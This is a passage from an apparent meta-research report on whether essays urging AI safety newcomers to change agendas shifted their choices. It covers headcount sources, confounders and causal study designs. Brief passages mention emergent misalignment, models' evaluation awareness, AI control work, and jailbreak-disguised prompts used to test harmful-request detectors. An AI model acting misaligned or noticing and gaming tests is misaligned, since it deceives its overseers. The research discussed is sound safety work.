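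The review treats technical research largely as one category, so it can't show whether interpretability employers have more trouble hiring than others. It does indicate the level of competition, with 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish research fellowships in 2026 and many of these programmes accepting fewer than 3% of applicants. Employers in a crowded agenda, like MATS mentors, could therefore probably fill their junior places even if many newcomers lost interest.

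### Headcounts by organisation and by agenda

According to a public estimate from September 2025, the technical AI safety workforce roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 300 to about 600 full-time equivalents. The estimate is based on a list of organisations found through web searches and an AI research tool, with staff numbers based mostly on their websites. It leaves out people who work on safety outside these organisations, such as academics who don't call their work AI safety. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the list counted 10 people there when about 18 was more accurate, and that many Chinese groups were missing.

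Some of the growth may come from a more complete list. The 2025 version gives one size for each organisation, and the listed sizes of those founded by 2022 add up to about 400, about 100 more than the earlier estimate. These organisations may have hired the extra people after 2022, or the earlier estimate may have missed them. If it missed all of them, the field grew by a little over half instead of doubling. The list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other.

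The list sorts whole organisations by agenda, so it is only a rough guide to which agendas people work on. Its interpretability organisations have 122 people, a fifth of the field, but 40 of them are at Anthropic, whose safety staff also work on other things. The list puts Google DeepMind under miscellaneous research. A newcomer who joined Anthropic to work on control would therefore raise the interpretability total, while one who joined Nanda's interpretability team at DeepMind would not.

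The small agendas depend even more on single organisations. Control has 11 people on the list, ten of them at Redwood Research. Agent foundations has eight, down from 18 before the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned from technical research to advocacy in 2024. One organisation's decision caused this drop, which would have happened even if newcomers were as interested in the agenda as before.

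*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates headcounts for individual agendas, which is closer to what a study of the calls would need. The estimates are rough, since Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry. For iterative alignment (adjusting models by training them on feedback about their output), the review estimates more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense", because teams at most AI labs do this work. That estimate is almost as large as the organisation list's total for the whole field, so a researcher can't take the total from one source and an agenda's size from the other.

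The review appears every year, so comparing editions could track an agenda, but only if the agenda's boundaries stay the same. Pragmatic interpretability is a poor candidate because it probably includes people who would previously have been counted under another kind of interpretability. Emergent misalignment, the study of how training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave generally, is also a poor candidate because Arb Research describes it as a new agenda. Control and reverse engineering have more stable names and would be better choices.

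Even if the categories matched, ranges as wide as the 30 to 60 people given for pragmatic interpretability would hide most changes. If the next edition put that agenda at 40 to 80 people, the true change could be anywhere from a loss of 20 to a gain of 50.

The names in the review may be more useful than the totals. Daniel Tan, who left mechanistic interpretability at the end of 2024, appears in the 2025 edition under inoculation prompting, a training method that doesn't require looking inside the model. None of the headcounts would show Tan's move, but someone could find it by comparing names across editions. However, the lists are short selections, skewed towards people who have already published. They also overlap. Alex Cloud appears under inoculation prompting, emergent misalignment and unlearning, so adding up the agendas would count Cloud three times.

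### Why a halved inflow barely changes the stock

An agenda's headcount is a stock that shrinks each year by the number of people who leave and grows by the inflow of newcomers. Suppose an agenda has 120 people, about the size of interpretability in the organisation list, and each year 10% leave and 30 newcomers join. In the second case below, a call halves the inflow to 15, where it stays.

| Years after the call | Stock with 30 newcomers a year | Stock with 15 newcomers a year |
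|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 |
| 1 | 138 | 123 |
| 2 | 154 | 126 |
| 3 | 169 | 128 |

The call has halved the number of people joining the agenda each year, from 30 to 15, yet the agenda is still growing. With 10% of its members leaving each year, it would level off at 150 people, when departures equal arrivals. With the original inflow, it would have levelled off at 300. A critic who saw only that the headcount had risen by eight people three years after the call could wrongly conclude that nobody had listened.

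Adding the number of leavers to the yearly change in headcount gives the inflow, but small errors in the headcounts make the result unreliable. If each of two headcounts could be wrong by 10%, or about 12 people, the change between them could be wrong by 24, while halving the inflow alters that change by only 15. The number of leavers is also uncertain, because people who quit rarely announce it.

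Counting arrivals directly would be better. Archived staff pages show roughly when each person joined, and earlier papers or fellowship records can show whether they had worked in alignment before. A fall from 30 newcomers to 15 would be just large enough to distinguish from chance variation, and it would be visible in the first year.

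## Other causes that could produce the same shifts

A fall from 30 arrivals a year to 15 would show that fewer newcomers were joining an agenda, but not why. The cause could be a confounder, which is something other than the call that affects newcomers' choices and changes at about the same time. A confounder can make a call look more effective than it was or hide a real response, and the same one can do both because the four calls did not all recommend the same kind of work. For example, a new kind of experiment on current models might hide a response to Wentworth, who wanted people on the hardest problems, and exaggerate the response to the DeepMind essay.

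### Money, mentors and jobs

Funders who specify topics can change what newcomers work on without persuading them of anything. Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals, for example, favoured practical uses of model internals, so papers funded through it would make the response to the DeepMind essay look larger than it was.

Funding had earlier drawn newcomers to interpretability. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes tens of millions of dollars going into the field after early successes, such as finding a feature for "God" in a model with only 512 neurons. That work came out in October 2023, two months after Segerie's essay, so the money would tend to hide any response to it. Papers usually name their funders, so a researcher could exclude papers funded by topic-specific grants and check whether the shift remains in the rest.

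When mentors change direction, their fellows' projects change too. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes several MATS projects that Nanda and colleagues supervised. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando used sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up, and came across features that respond to people and things the model knows about. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared reasoning models with their base models, starting with a simple measure of where the two models' predictions diverge. The second project is closer to what the essay recommends. A fellow could have ended up on either project without changing their own views, depending on their supervisors' interests that year.

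New jobs could also explain a shift after *PSA*, Nguyen and Barnett's June 2026 notice. *PSA* mentions that Sequent, one of the few organisations they thought probably worked on alignment, had announced itself only the day before. Someone who joined Sequent that autumn might have read the notice, the announcement or both. Any rise in this kind of work after June would look like a response to *PSA*, even if the new jobs had caused all of it.

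Employers may also have commercial reasons for preferring one agenda. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth imagines the head of an AI lab who consults two safety thinkers and adopts the views of the one whose model leaves some room for racing to build advanced AI. The lab would then hire for work that fits those views, whatever newcomers thought of them.

The topics of forum posts also depend on who is mentoring. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) discusses how to define a circuit inside a neural network. Its author was a fellow at Iliad, mentored by Dmitry Vaintrob, who wrote half of LessWrong's interpretability posts in January 2025. A count by tag would treat this author as a newcomer who chose interpretability despite the calls, but they might have written about something else with another mentor.

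The best way to test whether mentor supply explains a shift would be to track applicants per place only in streams that kept the same mentor and topic.

### Tools and courses

Newcomers with limited time and computing power often choose projects they can start quickly. TransformerLens, a free software library, lets people record and edit a model's internal activations with a few lines of code. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, lists the library among the things Nanda is best known for and credits him with making interpretability accessible to a much broader audience. The ARENA course includes exercises that use TransformerLens, so students have already done small interpretability experiments by the time they choose a final project. Segerie's figure of 14 interpretability projects out of 16 may therefore reflect the course as much as what the students thought was important.

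Gemma Scope had a similar effect on more advanced work. Training sparse autoencoders is expensive, but Google DeepMind released a large set of them in July 2024, so anyone studying its Gemma models could skip that step. The release came eleven months after Segerie's essay and five months before Wentworth's. Papers using these autoencoders would mostly have appeared from early 2025 onwards, so the release would make both calls look less effective than they were.

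Papers that use Gemma Scope are easy to find because they normally cite it. But removing them all would overcorrect, since some of their authors would have worked on interpretability anyway. It would be better to report a rough range, with one count that includes these papers and one that excludes them. For courses, old versions of the syllabus would show when each topic became easy to learn. Evaluators could then compare ARENA's final projects before and after a syllabus change, as well as before and after a call.

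Better teaching could just as easily make a call look more effective than it was. Nanda thought that control had weaker teaching material than interpretability. If someone improved that material, control would gain newcomers, and people would probably credit the most recent essay.

### Coding agents and output per person

AI agents that write code and run experiments change how many papers each researcher can produce, and they help some agendas more than others. David Demitri Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divides alignment work by how easily AI can take it over. The easiest work is carrying out a task someone has already specified, such as training a sparse autoencoder with given settings or building a control protocol from a written description. In March 2026, Africa judged that AI was already doing much of this work and would do nearly all of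 it within 6 to 12 months. He expected well-defined mathematical work to follow 6 to 12 months later. He thought AI was unlikely to automate the judgement needed to turn a vague worry into a precise question within 18 months.

Counts of papers would therefore favour experimental agendas for a while. Suppose 80 researchers do experiments, 20 do theory, and each writes one paper a year. Wentworth's call then persuades ten of the experimenters to move to theory, while coding agents double the output of the 70 who stay. Theory now has 30% of the people, up from 20%, but its share of papers has fallen from 20% to 18%. The call would seem to have failed, even though it increased the number of theorists by half. This bias may not last long, because AI became much better at mathematics during 2026.

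Job figures could be biased in the opposite direction. Africa advises funders to stop paying for people who mainly implement experiments and to invest in senior researchers with good judgement. If funders do this, newcomers will find fewer openings in experimental work and some will go elsewhere, which would look like agreement with Wentworth.

The number of papers on an agenda can grow without many newcomers joining it, and counting distinct authors as well as papers would reveal most of this problem. If an agenda's papers double while its authors increase by a tenth, cheaper experiments are a likelier explanation than many newcomers. Longer author lists would need a separate check, since a paper with six authors adds more to the author count than a paper with two.

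### New behaviour in models

Some topics grow because models start doing something worth studying. Researchers first reported emergent misalignment in February 2025, so no newcomer in 2024 could have chosen it. Since then, it must have drawn some people who would otherwise have gone into older agendas, including interpretability.

One MATS project that Nanda and colleagues supervised could be mistaken for a response to their essay. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a model from learning an unwanted lesson during fine-tuning without changing the training data. After several failed attempts, they found that they could do this by removing the parts of the model's activations that corresponded to the unwanted concept, which could also prevent emergent misalignment. The project used model internals for a practical purpose and measured success on a clear task, as the essay recommends,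 but it was finished before the essay came out.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested, is a second example. Nanda said in his talk on the pivot that researchers could not have studied it properly a year earlier, because models weren't capable enough. Better models would therefore have increased pragmatic work somewhat in 2026 even without the essay, and a before-and-after comparison would count that increase as an effect of the essay.

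For theory, other causes could instead hide a call's effect. One commenter on *PSA* observed that incremental work looks more exciting as AI improves, because current problems become more like the long-term ones people worry about. Another thought theoretical alignment was in a slump because people found it hard to see how the theory applied to current language models. If either is right, the share of newcomers choosing theory would have been falling anyway, and a call that merely stopped the fall would appear to have had no effect.

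To test whether new model behaviour caused a shift, a researcher could record which behaviour each project studied and the earliest model known to show it. New behaviour probably had little to do with a 2026 project on something models already did in 2023, but it could be the whole reason for a project on something that first appeared in late 2025.

### Leaving because the problem is too hard

An agenda's membership can change without anyone being persuaded of anything. In Wentworth's example of two invented newcomers, Alice gives up on eliciting latent knowledge because she is stuck, while Bob stays with debate, an easier topic, because it yields results that funders can see.

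When newcomers drop hard problems more often than other problems, counting only those who remain hides much of the response to any call in favour of hard problems. Suppose that 30 of every 100 newcomers choose a hard problem before such a call and 45 do so afterwards. In both groups, a fifth of those on hard problems are still working on them a year later, compared with four-fifths of those on other problems. Among the people who remain, the share on hard problems rises from 10% to 17%, or seven percentage points, although the share who chose them rose by 15 points.

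Wentworth's third newcomer, Carol, would be even harder to detect. She keeps working on eliciting latent knowledge but adds an assumption that removes the difficult part. Any topic count would still list her under the hard problem as long as she used its name for her work.

Difficulty can also drive people out of a crowded agenda. Someone who spent 2024 working on sparse autoencoders, only to have a much simpler method beat their results, was in Alice's position, although interpretability as a whole looked more like Bob's. Daniel Tan left after six months without much progress. If many others did the same in 2025, interpretability would have lost people before the DeepMind essay came out, and more would probably have left afterwards even without it.

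Fellowships can best measure this because they know what people started working on as well as what they published. A list of abandoned projects, with the month each one stopped and the reason the fellow gave at the time, would help distinguish people who left because they were stuck from those who left because an argument persuaded them.

### When the same results cause the call and the shift

Research results are a more serious problem than the other causes because they can persuade both the person who writes a call and the newcomers who seem to respond to it. The newcomers' choices would then match the call even if none of them had read it.

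The research behind the DeepMind essay began with a promising result. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), published on 4 October 2023, reported that a sparse autoencoder could extract many understandable features from a one-layer language model. Applications for the winter MATS cohort opened 16 days later, so newcomers who might have been responding to Segerie's essay were choosing streams just after the agenda's most encouraging result in years. That timing would hide a response to Segerie's essay, as would the funding that followed.

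Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Nanda said he had learned little in the first half of the year, when the team was mainly trying to raise the autoencoders' score for reconstructing a model's activity. The team made progress when it started asking what the technique was useful for.

On 26 March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, published a test of whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests. They compared a linear probe, which used all of a model's activations at one point in the network, with a detector that used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They had expected the second detector to cope better with unfamiliar requests, because using only a few meaningful features should make it less likely to rely on accidents of its training data.

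They trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts, including harmful ones disguised with jailbreaks (text designed to get past a model's refusals). They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks not seen in training. The linear probe was almost perfect on both sets. A detector with a single feature could not fit the training data, and one with about 20 features worked on familiar prompts but did noticeably worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

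The project's one success with sparse autoencoders was that they quickly revealed misleading patterns in the team's data, such as differences in formatting between harmful and harmless prompts. But Smith and colleagues gave research on improving them a lower priority, and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. They said their own results would not have been enough to change course, but similar findings from other groups persuaded them. One of those groups had published *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* in February 2025. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, its members described being fooled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong enough simple method for comparison.

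The DeepMind essay appeared on 1 December 2025, eight months after the team's results, and described a change the team had made over the previous year. Nanda had already told Wiblin in a July interview that the most ambitious version of the agenda was probably dead. By December, newcomers could have reached the same conclusion from the papers, the March post, the interview or their own failed projects.

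The delay between choosing a project and publishing a paper can by itself make the essay look influential. Suppose that 30 newcomers switched to pragmatic projects because of results from early 2025, and that their first papers came out at a steady rate over the 18 months from September 2025. Five of these papers would appear in the six months before the essay and ten in the six months after it. The number of pragmatic papers would double, even though all 30 newcomers had decided to switch before the essay existed.

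The most useful evidence would be what newcomers wrote between 26 March and 1 December 2025, especially project proposals and fellowship applications. If proposals to work on sparse autoencoders fell sharply in those eight months, the results had an effect independent of the essay. A fall that began only in December would be better evidence that the essay had an effect, but still not conclusive, because negative results kept appearing. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) reports a test on artificial data with known true features. Three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of those features, despite scoring well on the usual measure of reconstruction.

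The essay may still have mattered. Many newcomers would never have read a long technical post about probes, and Nanda and colleagues turned the post's lesson into general advice about choosing projects. The results influenced those newcomers partly through the essay, so it makes little sense to credit only one of them.

### The pull back towards interpretability in late 2026

In autumn 2026, new claims about neurons gave newcomers a reason to return to the work that the DeepMind essay had played down. Interpretability researchers had largely given up on reading individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers used sparse autoencoders to try to separate those concepts.

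In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the original evidence. He estimated that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He blamed the earlier failures mostly on poor tools and flaws in the models' design. Neurons that still seem to mix ideas have often expanded from one idea to a related one. His example is a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself".

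The essay reached far more people than most interpretability research. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an *MIT Technology Review* article, one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year. Christopher Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis.

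Supporting technical work followed in November. On the 10th, Cammarata's colleagues released a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), and an online atlas of neurons, which could attract newcomers as Gemma Scope did. On the 23rd, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, on Anthropic's alignment blog, that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Their second report, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, had more mixed results on practical tasks. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods did.

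The argument is far from settled. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, though the share of neurons needed fell. An exciting claim can still attract enough newcomers to fill an application round before anyone has checked it.

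A rise in interpretability applications in early 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that newcomers had rejected the earlier calls. The timing is a particular problem for the DeepMind essay, because conference papers from the people who responded to it are due in spring 2027. For *PSA*, the new claims affect the last eight weeks of the first six months.

Like DeepMind's, Cammarata's essay encouraged work that had already started. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had reported in January, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with related findings from November 2025. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, published two reports 39 days after Cammarata's essay. They had probably started before it came out, but a study that dated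 people's choices by publication would count their work as inspired by the essay. Recording when each project began, and whether it studied neurons or learned features, would avoid that mistake.

### Calls and rival events, 2023 to 2026

The table lists the four calls with the main events that could have moved newcomers at around the same time.

| Date | Call or event | Direction of pull |
|---|---|---|
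| August 2023 | Call: Segerie's essay | Away from interpretability |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues extract readable features from a small model | Towards interpretability |
| 2024 | MIRI turns from technical research to advocacy | Away from agent foundations |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind releases Gemma Scope | Towards interpretability |
| December 2024 | Call: Wentworth's essay | Towards the hardest problems |
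| February 2025 | Researchers report emergent misalignment | Towards experiments on current models |
| February and March 2025 | Two groups report poor results for sparse autoencoders | Away from ambitious interpretability |
| April 2025 | Open Philanthropy's request for proposals closes | Towards control and applied interpretability |
| December 2025 | Call: the DeepMind essay | Towards pragmatic interpretability |
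| Early 2026 | Coding agents take over many routine experiments | Towards experimental agendas, in counts of papers |
| June 2026 | Sequent announces itself | Towards superintelligent alignment |
| June 2026 | Call: *PSA*, which makes no explicit request | Possibly towards superintelligent alignment |
| October and November 2026 | Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap report that neurons are easier to understand than expected | Towards mechanistic interpretability |

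Other causes are easiest to rule out for Segerie's essay, but only for about seven weeks, until *Towards Monosemanticity* came out. He was arguing against the trend of the time, so the trend can't easily explain both his essay and a move away from interpretability. The main events of the following year also drew newcomers toward interpretability. A clear fall in interest would therefore have been fairly good evidence that newcomers had listened, while a rise would be little evidence either way. Applications to MATS opened after those seven weeks, so the remaining evidence is mostly forum posts and comments.

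The effect of Wentworth's essay is the hardest to separate from other causes, because the emergent misalignment and sparse-autoencoder results and a $40 million request for proposals all arrived within about three months. A new employer appeared the day before *PSA*, and a new grant round followed 17 days after it. The DeepMind essay was followed by the longest quiet period, more than ten months until Cammarata's essay, but the change the DeepMind essay called for was already under way when it appeared.

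## Study designs that could isolate the effect of a call

To separate the effect of a call from the effects of other events around the same time, researchers need to estimate what newcomers would have chosen without the call. The easiest estimate to make uses data from the agenda's past.

### Extending the earlier trend

An interrupted time series fits a line to the period before an event, extends that line, and measures how far the later figures depart from it. The standard equation, which appears in slightly different notation in *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted*, is:

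y = b0 + b1·t + b2·D + b3·(t − T)·D + error

For interpretability's share of newcomers, the symbols mean:

- y is the percentage of newcomers who choose interpretability in one round of applications.
- t is the number of the round, counting from 0, and T is the number of the first round after the call.
- b0 is the share in round 0, and b1 is the change from each round to the next before the call.
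- D is 0 before the call and 1 from round T onwards.
- b2 is the sudden change in the share at round T.
- b3 is the change in the slope, or how many extra points the share gains or loses in each later round.
- The error is everything the line misses, including chance. Errors in neighbouring rounds are often similar (autocorrelation), for instance because the same mentors return, and ignoring this makes a result look more certain than it is.

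Suppose interpretability's share starts at 30% and gains two points a round, a trend that would bring it to 42% in round 6 and 44% in round 7. A call appears just before round 6, and the actual shares are 37% and 38%. Then b2 is −5, because the share immediately dropped five points below the trend, and b3 is −1, because the gap grew by one point in the next round.

It is easy to write t·D in place of (t − T)·D by mistake. b2 would then compare the two lines at round 0, long before the call, and the same data would give a b2 of +1, which looks as if the call had attracted people. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) gave a definition that could mislead readers about the coefficients, and its corrigendum (2020) replaced it with one that counts time from the intervention.

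The equation has four coefficients, so it needs at least two rounds on each side of the call, and with only four rounds it would fit perfectly whatever had happened. The published rules of thumb collected in *The performance of interrupted time series designs* (van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens, 2024) require six, eight or twelve points on each side. MATS runs about two cohorts a year, so the most lenient rule would require three years of cohorts on each side of a call and the strictest would require six, but all four calls appeared within 34 months. Shorter series have been used elsewhere. *Exogenous shocks and citizens' satisfaction with governmental policies* used four survey rounds before the 2008 financial crisis and five after, and acknowledges that this was about half the minimum.

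MATS has application data for five cohorts. Two of those application rounds came before Wentworth's essay and three came after, but the last one switched to central review, which could itself change the slope. Only one round came after the DeepMind essay, so nobody could distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual one.

Waiting for more cohorts would improve the estimates only slowly. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, simulated thousands of series and found that estimates from ten periods were consistently unreliable. MATS numbers its summer 2026 cohort 10, so the programme's complete history is only about that long. With 20 periods and moderate autocorrelation, a sudden change had to be about three times the size of the random noise to be detected 80% of the time. In a cohort of 120 fellows with 30% in interpretability, chance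 alone produces noise of about four percentage points. With 20 cohorts, or ten years of data, the design could therefore detect a sudden change of 12 or 13 points 80% of the time.

Adding the later calls to the model makes its estimates less stable. When van Leeuwen and colleagues added a second school closure to a model of Dutch test scores, the estimated change in slope after the first closure went from −7.3 to −1.5. They had data on more than 42,000 pupils, but that could not make up for having very few test dates after the first closure.

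Monthly records come closer to meeting the rules. LessWrong posts since January 2022 cover 19 full months before Segerie's essay and 15 between his essay and Wentworth's, but newcomers and established researchers both write these posts. An introductory course would provide a better series if it started new groups every month and asked each participant which agenda they would choose. That would produce 12 data points a year, all about newcomers.

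Even a long series can't separate the effect of a call from the effects of rival causes. For example, any series based on placements would include, in b2 or b3, the effect of the cut in interpretability's share that Rocket and colleagues planned after Segerie's essay. Removing that effect requires a comparison group.

### When the comparison agendas gain the leavers

Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the call, the difference between their changes is the effect of the call. Other alignment agendas seem an obvious choice for the unaffected group, since they share fellowships, funders and news with the affected one.

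The difficulty is that the agendas' shares always add up to 100%. Suppose newcomers split 40/30/30 among interpretability, AI control and evaluations, and nothing else is changing. Suppose also that a call persuades a quarter of those who would have chosen interpretability to go elsewhere.

| | Interpretability | AI control | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| After the call | 30% | 35% | 35% |
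| Change | −10 | +5 | +5 |

Interpretability lost ten points, but difference-in-differences also subtracts the comparison agenda's five-point gain, giving −10 − 5 = −15, which overstates the exit by half. If all the leavers had gone to AI control, a comparison with AI control would give −20, and a comparison with evaluations would give the correct −10. Researchers would therefore need to know where people had gone before they could choose the right comparison.

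The same thing happens in other fields when people can avoid a policy by going to a neighbouring area. *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025) gives the example of Philadelphia's tax on sweetened drinks, after which purchases fell in the city and rose nearby. Using those nearby areas as the comparison would exaggerate the effect of the tax.

Using shares also undermines the method's main assumption. Difference-in-differences requires that, without the call, every agenda's share would have changed by the same number of points. Because shares must add up to 100%, this is possible only if none of them would have changed. The method therefore assumes that the field would have stayed at 40/30/30, and the comparison agendas provide no information about outside trends. Averaging over more comparison agendas does reduce the overstatement. With ten, a ten-point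 exit appears as 11 points, wherever the leavers went.

Using counts instead of shares solves part of the problem. Suppose that, of 1,000 newcomers, 400 would have chosen interpretability, 300 AI control and 300 a third agenda, but 100 of the first group start making videos about AI risk instead, as Segerie's advice allowed. Each agenda now has 300 people. AI control's share has risen by more than three points although nobody joined it, but its count hasn't changed, so a comparison of counts gives the correct loss of 100. If the 100 leavers instead split evenly between the other two agendas, the counts become 300, 350 and 350, and the comparison gives −150, which is again too large by half.

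Log-ratios have the same strength and weakness. A log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio between two agendas' sizes, so doubling and halving count as equally large changes. When the leavers start making videos, the ratio of interpretability to AI control falls from 400/300 to 300/300, a 25% drop, which matches the share of people interpretability lost. When they join the other agendas, the ratio falls to 300/350, a 36% drop.

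A comparison group outside alignment avoids the problem if its members choose among similar topics and few of them read the essay. *Compositional Difference-in-Differences* (Boussim, 2025) gives a method for comparing two such populations. It assumes that, without the event, the ratios between categories would have changed by the same proportion in both. A researcher multiplies each of the exposed population's starting shares by the growth factor of that category's share in the unexposed population, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. In this invented example, the exposed group is the field from the previous table, but outside trends now also affect it.

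| | Interpretability | AI control | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed group, before and after | 50% to 45% | 25% to 30% | 25% to 25% |
| Growth factor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Exposed group, before | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Exposed group, expected without the call | 35.3% | 35.3% | 29.4% |
| Exposed group, observed | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Effect of the call | −5.3 | −0.3 | +5.6 |

About half of interpretability's ten-point fall and all of AI control's gain would have happened without the call, so the people it persuaded ended up in evaluations. The effects add up to zero because the shares must total 100%.

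Multiplying also avoids impossible results for small agendas. If agent foundations had 3% of the exposed group, and its share of the unexposed group fell from 10% to 5%, subtraction would give a share of −2%, while Boussim's method would give about 1.5%. The method fails if a category is empty, because zero has no logarithm. Boussim suggests adding a small amount to every count, but the choice of amount can determine the result. If an agenda goes from no applicants to three, the rise is sevenfold after adding 0.5 to each count and 31-fold after adding 0.1. Merging tiny agendas before the analysis is safer.

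The method also works for counts under the stronger assumption that, without the call, each agenda's count would have grown at the same rate in both groups. If the number of interpretability researchers rose from 200 to 300 in the unexposed group, it should have risen from 400 to 600 in the exposed group. If it rose only to 480, the call left the exposed group with a fifth fewer interpretability researchers than expected.

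The best unexposed group is probably doctoral students who publish their first paper on neural networks without any link to a safety organisation. They also hear about new tools and surprising results, but mostly don't see forum essays. Boussim's method also requires that the call has no indirect effect on them. People turned away from crowded fellowship streams could apply to the same university labs, which would break this condition, so the researchers would need to check where rejected applicants went.

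### Building a comparison from several fields

No single field is likely to have grown in the same way as interpretability. The synthetic control method, described in *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021), would instead compare it with a weighted average of several fields that the call didn't affect. The researcher chooses weights between zero and one, adding up to one, so that the average matches interpretability before the call. If interpretability's intake grew by 25% a year before the call, and intake in two other fields grew by 10% and 40%, an equal mix of the two would match it. If those fields then grew by 20% and 50% after the call, the mix would predict 35% growth for interpretability. Actual growth of 15% would suggest that the call reduced growth by 20 percentage points.

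Abadie's conditions for using synthetic control are hard to meet here. If interpretability grew faster than every other candidate, no weighted average of them can match it. A close match over a short history can easily be accidental, and a small effect can't be distinguished from ordinary variation. People may also have reacted before the official date, as they could have done with the DeepMind essay. In such cases, Abadie advises backdating the event to a time before anyone could have reacted. For the DeepMind essay, that would be before the team published its disappointing results in March 2025, but the estimate would then combine the effects of the results and the essay.

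Agendas that gained leavers can stay in the analysis if the researcher accounts for that gain. Cao and Dowd (2019), in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, estimate the direct effect and the spillovers together, and offer a test of whether the researcher has described the spillovers correctly. Di Stefano and Mellace (2024), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, build a comparison for every unit the event might have affected, then solve for all the effects at once.

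Suppose, for example, that the comparison for interpretability is half evaluations and half an outside field, and the comparison for evaluations is 40% interpretability and 60% the outside field. If the call changes interpretability by −10 and evaluations by +5, the raw estimate for interpretability is −10 − 0.5 × 5 = −12.5, and the raw estimate for evaluations is 5 − 0.4 × (−10) = 9. A researcher who knows only the weights and the raw estimates can solve two equations to recover the true effects, −10 and +5. The outside field is essential because, if each agenda were the other's only comparison, the two equations would contain the same information and have no single solution.

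### How large a change a study could detect

Before choosing a design, researchers should work out the smallest change it could reliably find. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that a real change of that size has an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result, while a study of no change has a 5% chance of producing one by luck. For two rounds of equal size, the general formula in J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide for people who design randomised trials, becomes:

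smallest detectable change ≈ 2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share before the call, and n is the number of people in each round. The 2 inside the square root accounts for chance error in both rounds. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the number of standard errors a result must reach to be significant at the 5% level, and 0.84, the extra margin needed to reach significance 80% of the time. With a share of 30% and 120 fellows in each cohort, the square root is 0.059 and the smallest detectable change is about 17 percentage points. The table repeats the calculation for other groups, using numbers from summer 2026.

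| Group compared between two rounds | Number in each round | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| Streams, if all fellows in a stream share its agenda | 34 | 31.1 points |
| Fellows, if each chose independently | 120 | 16.6 points |
| People who applied to at least one stream | 1,059 | 5.6 points |
| First-time applicants | 1,633 | 4.5 points |
| All applicants | 2,200 | 3.9 points |

The 120 fellows did not choose their topics independently. If all fellows work on their stream's topic, the effective sample size is the number of streams, and MATS counted 34 in its empirical track. For less extreme cases, J-PAL divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the average group size and the ICC (intracluster correlation) runs from 0, if members of a group are no more alike than strangers, to 1, if they are identical. With an average of 3.5 fellows per stream and an ICC of 0.5,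 the 120 fellows count as about 53 independent people, and the smallest detectable change is 25 points.

A cohort list could therefore reveal only a very large fall in the share of newcomers choosing interpretability. Data on applicants could reveal much smaller falls, but the 3.9-point figure assumes that all 2,200 applicants name a first choice, which MATS has not asked them to do. Adding a comparison group of the same size brings in two more sources of chance error and raises the figure to 5.5 points. To detect a two-point fall, the effect of an essay that moved 20 in every 1,000 newcomers, a study would need about 8,200 applicants in each round.

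These are also best cases, because the formula accounts only for chance differences between individuals. Events that affect everyone in a round add variation that a larger sample doesn't reduce.

### Testing the method on false dates

To see how much a series varies without a call, a researcher can pick a false date before the real one, ignore everything from the real date onwards, and repeat the analysis. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) calls this backdating. An "effect" at the false date suggests that the method picks up something other than the call. The test should repeat every step of the analysis, because any step could introduce a fault. *Dynamic causal inference with time series data* (2026) does this with a randomly chosen earlier date.

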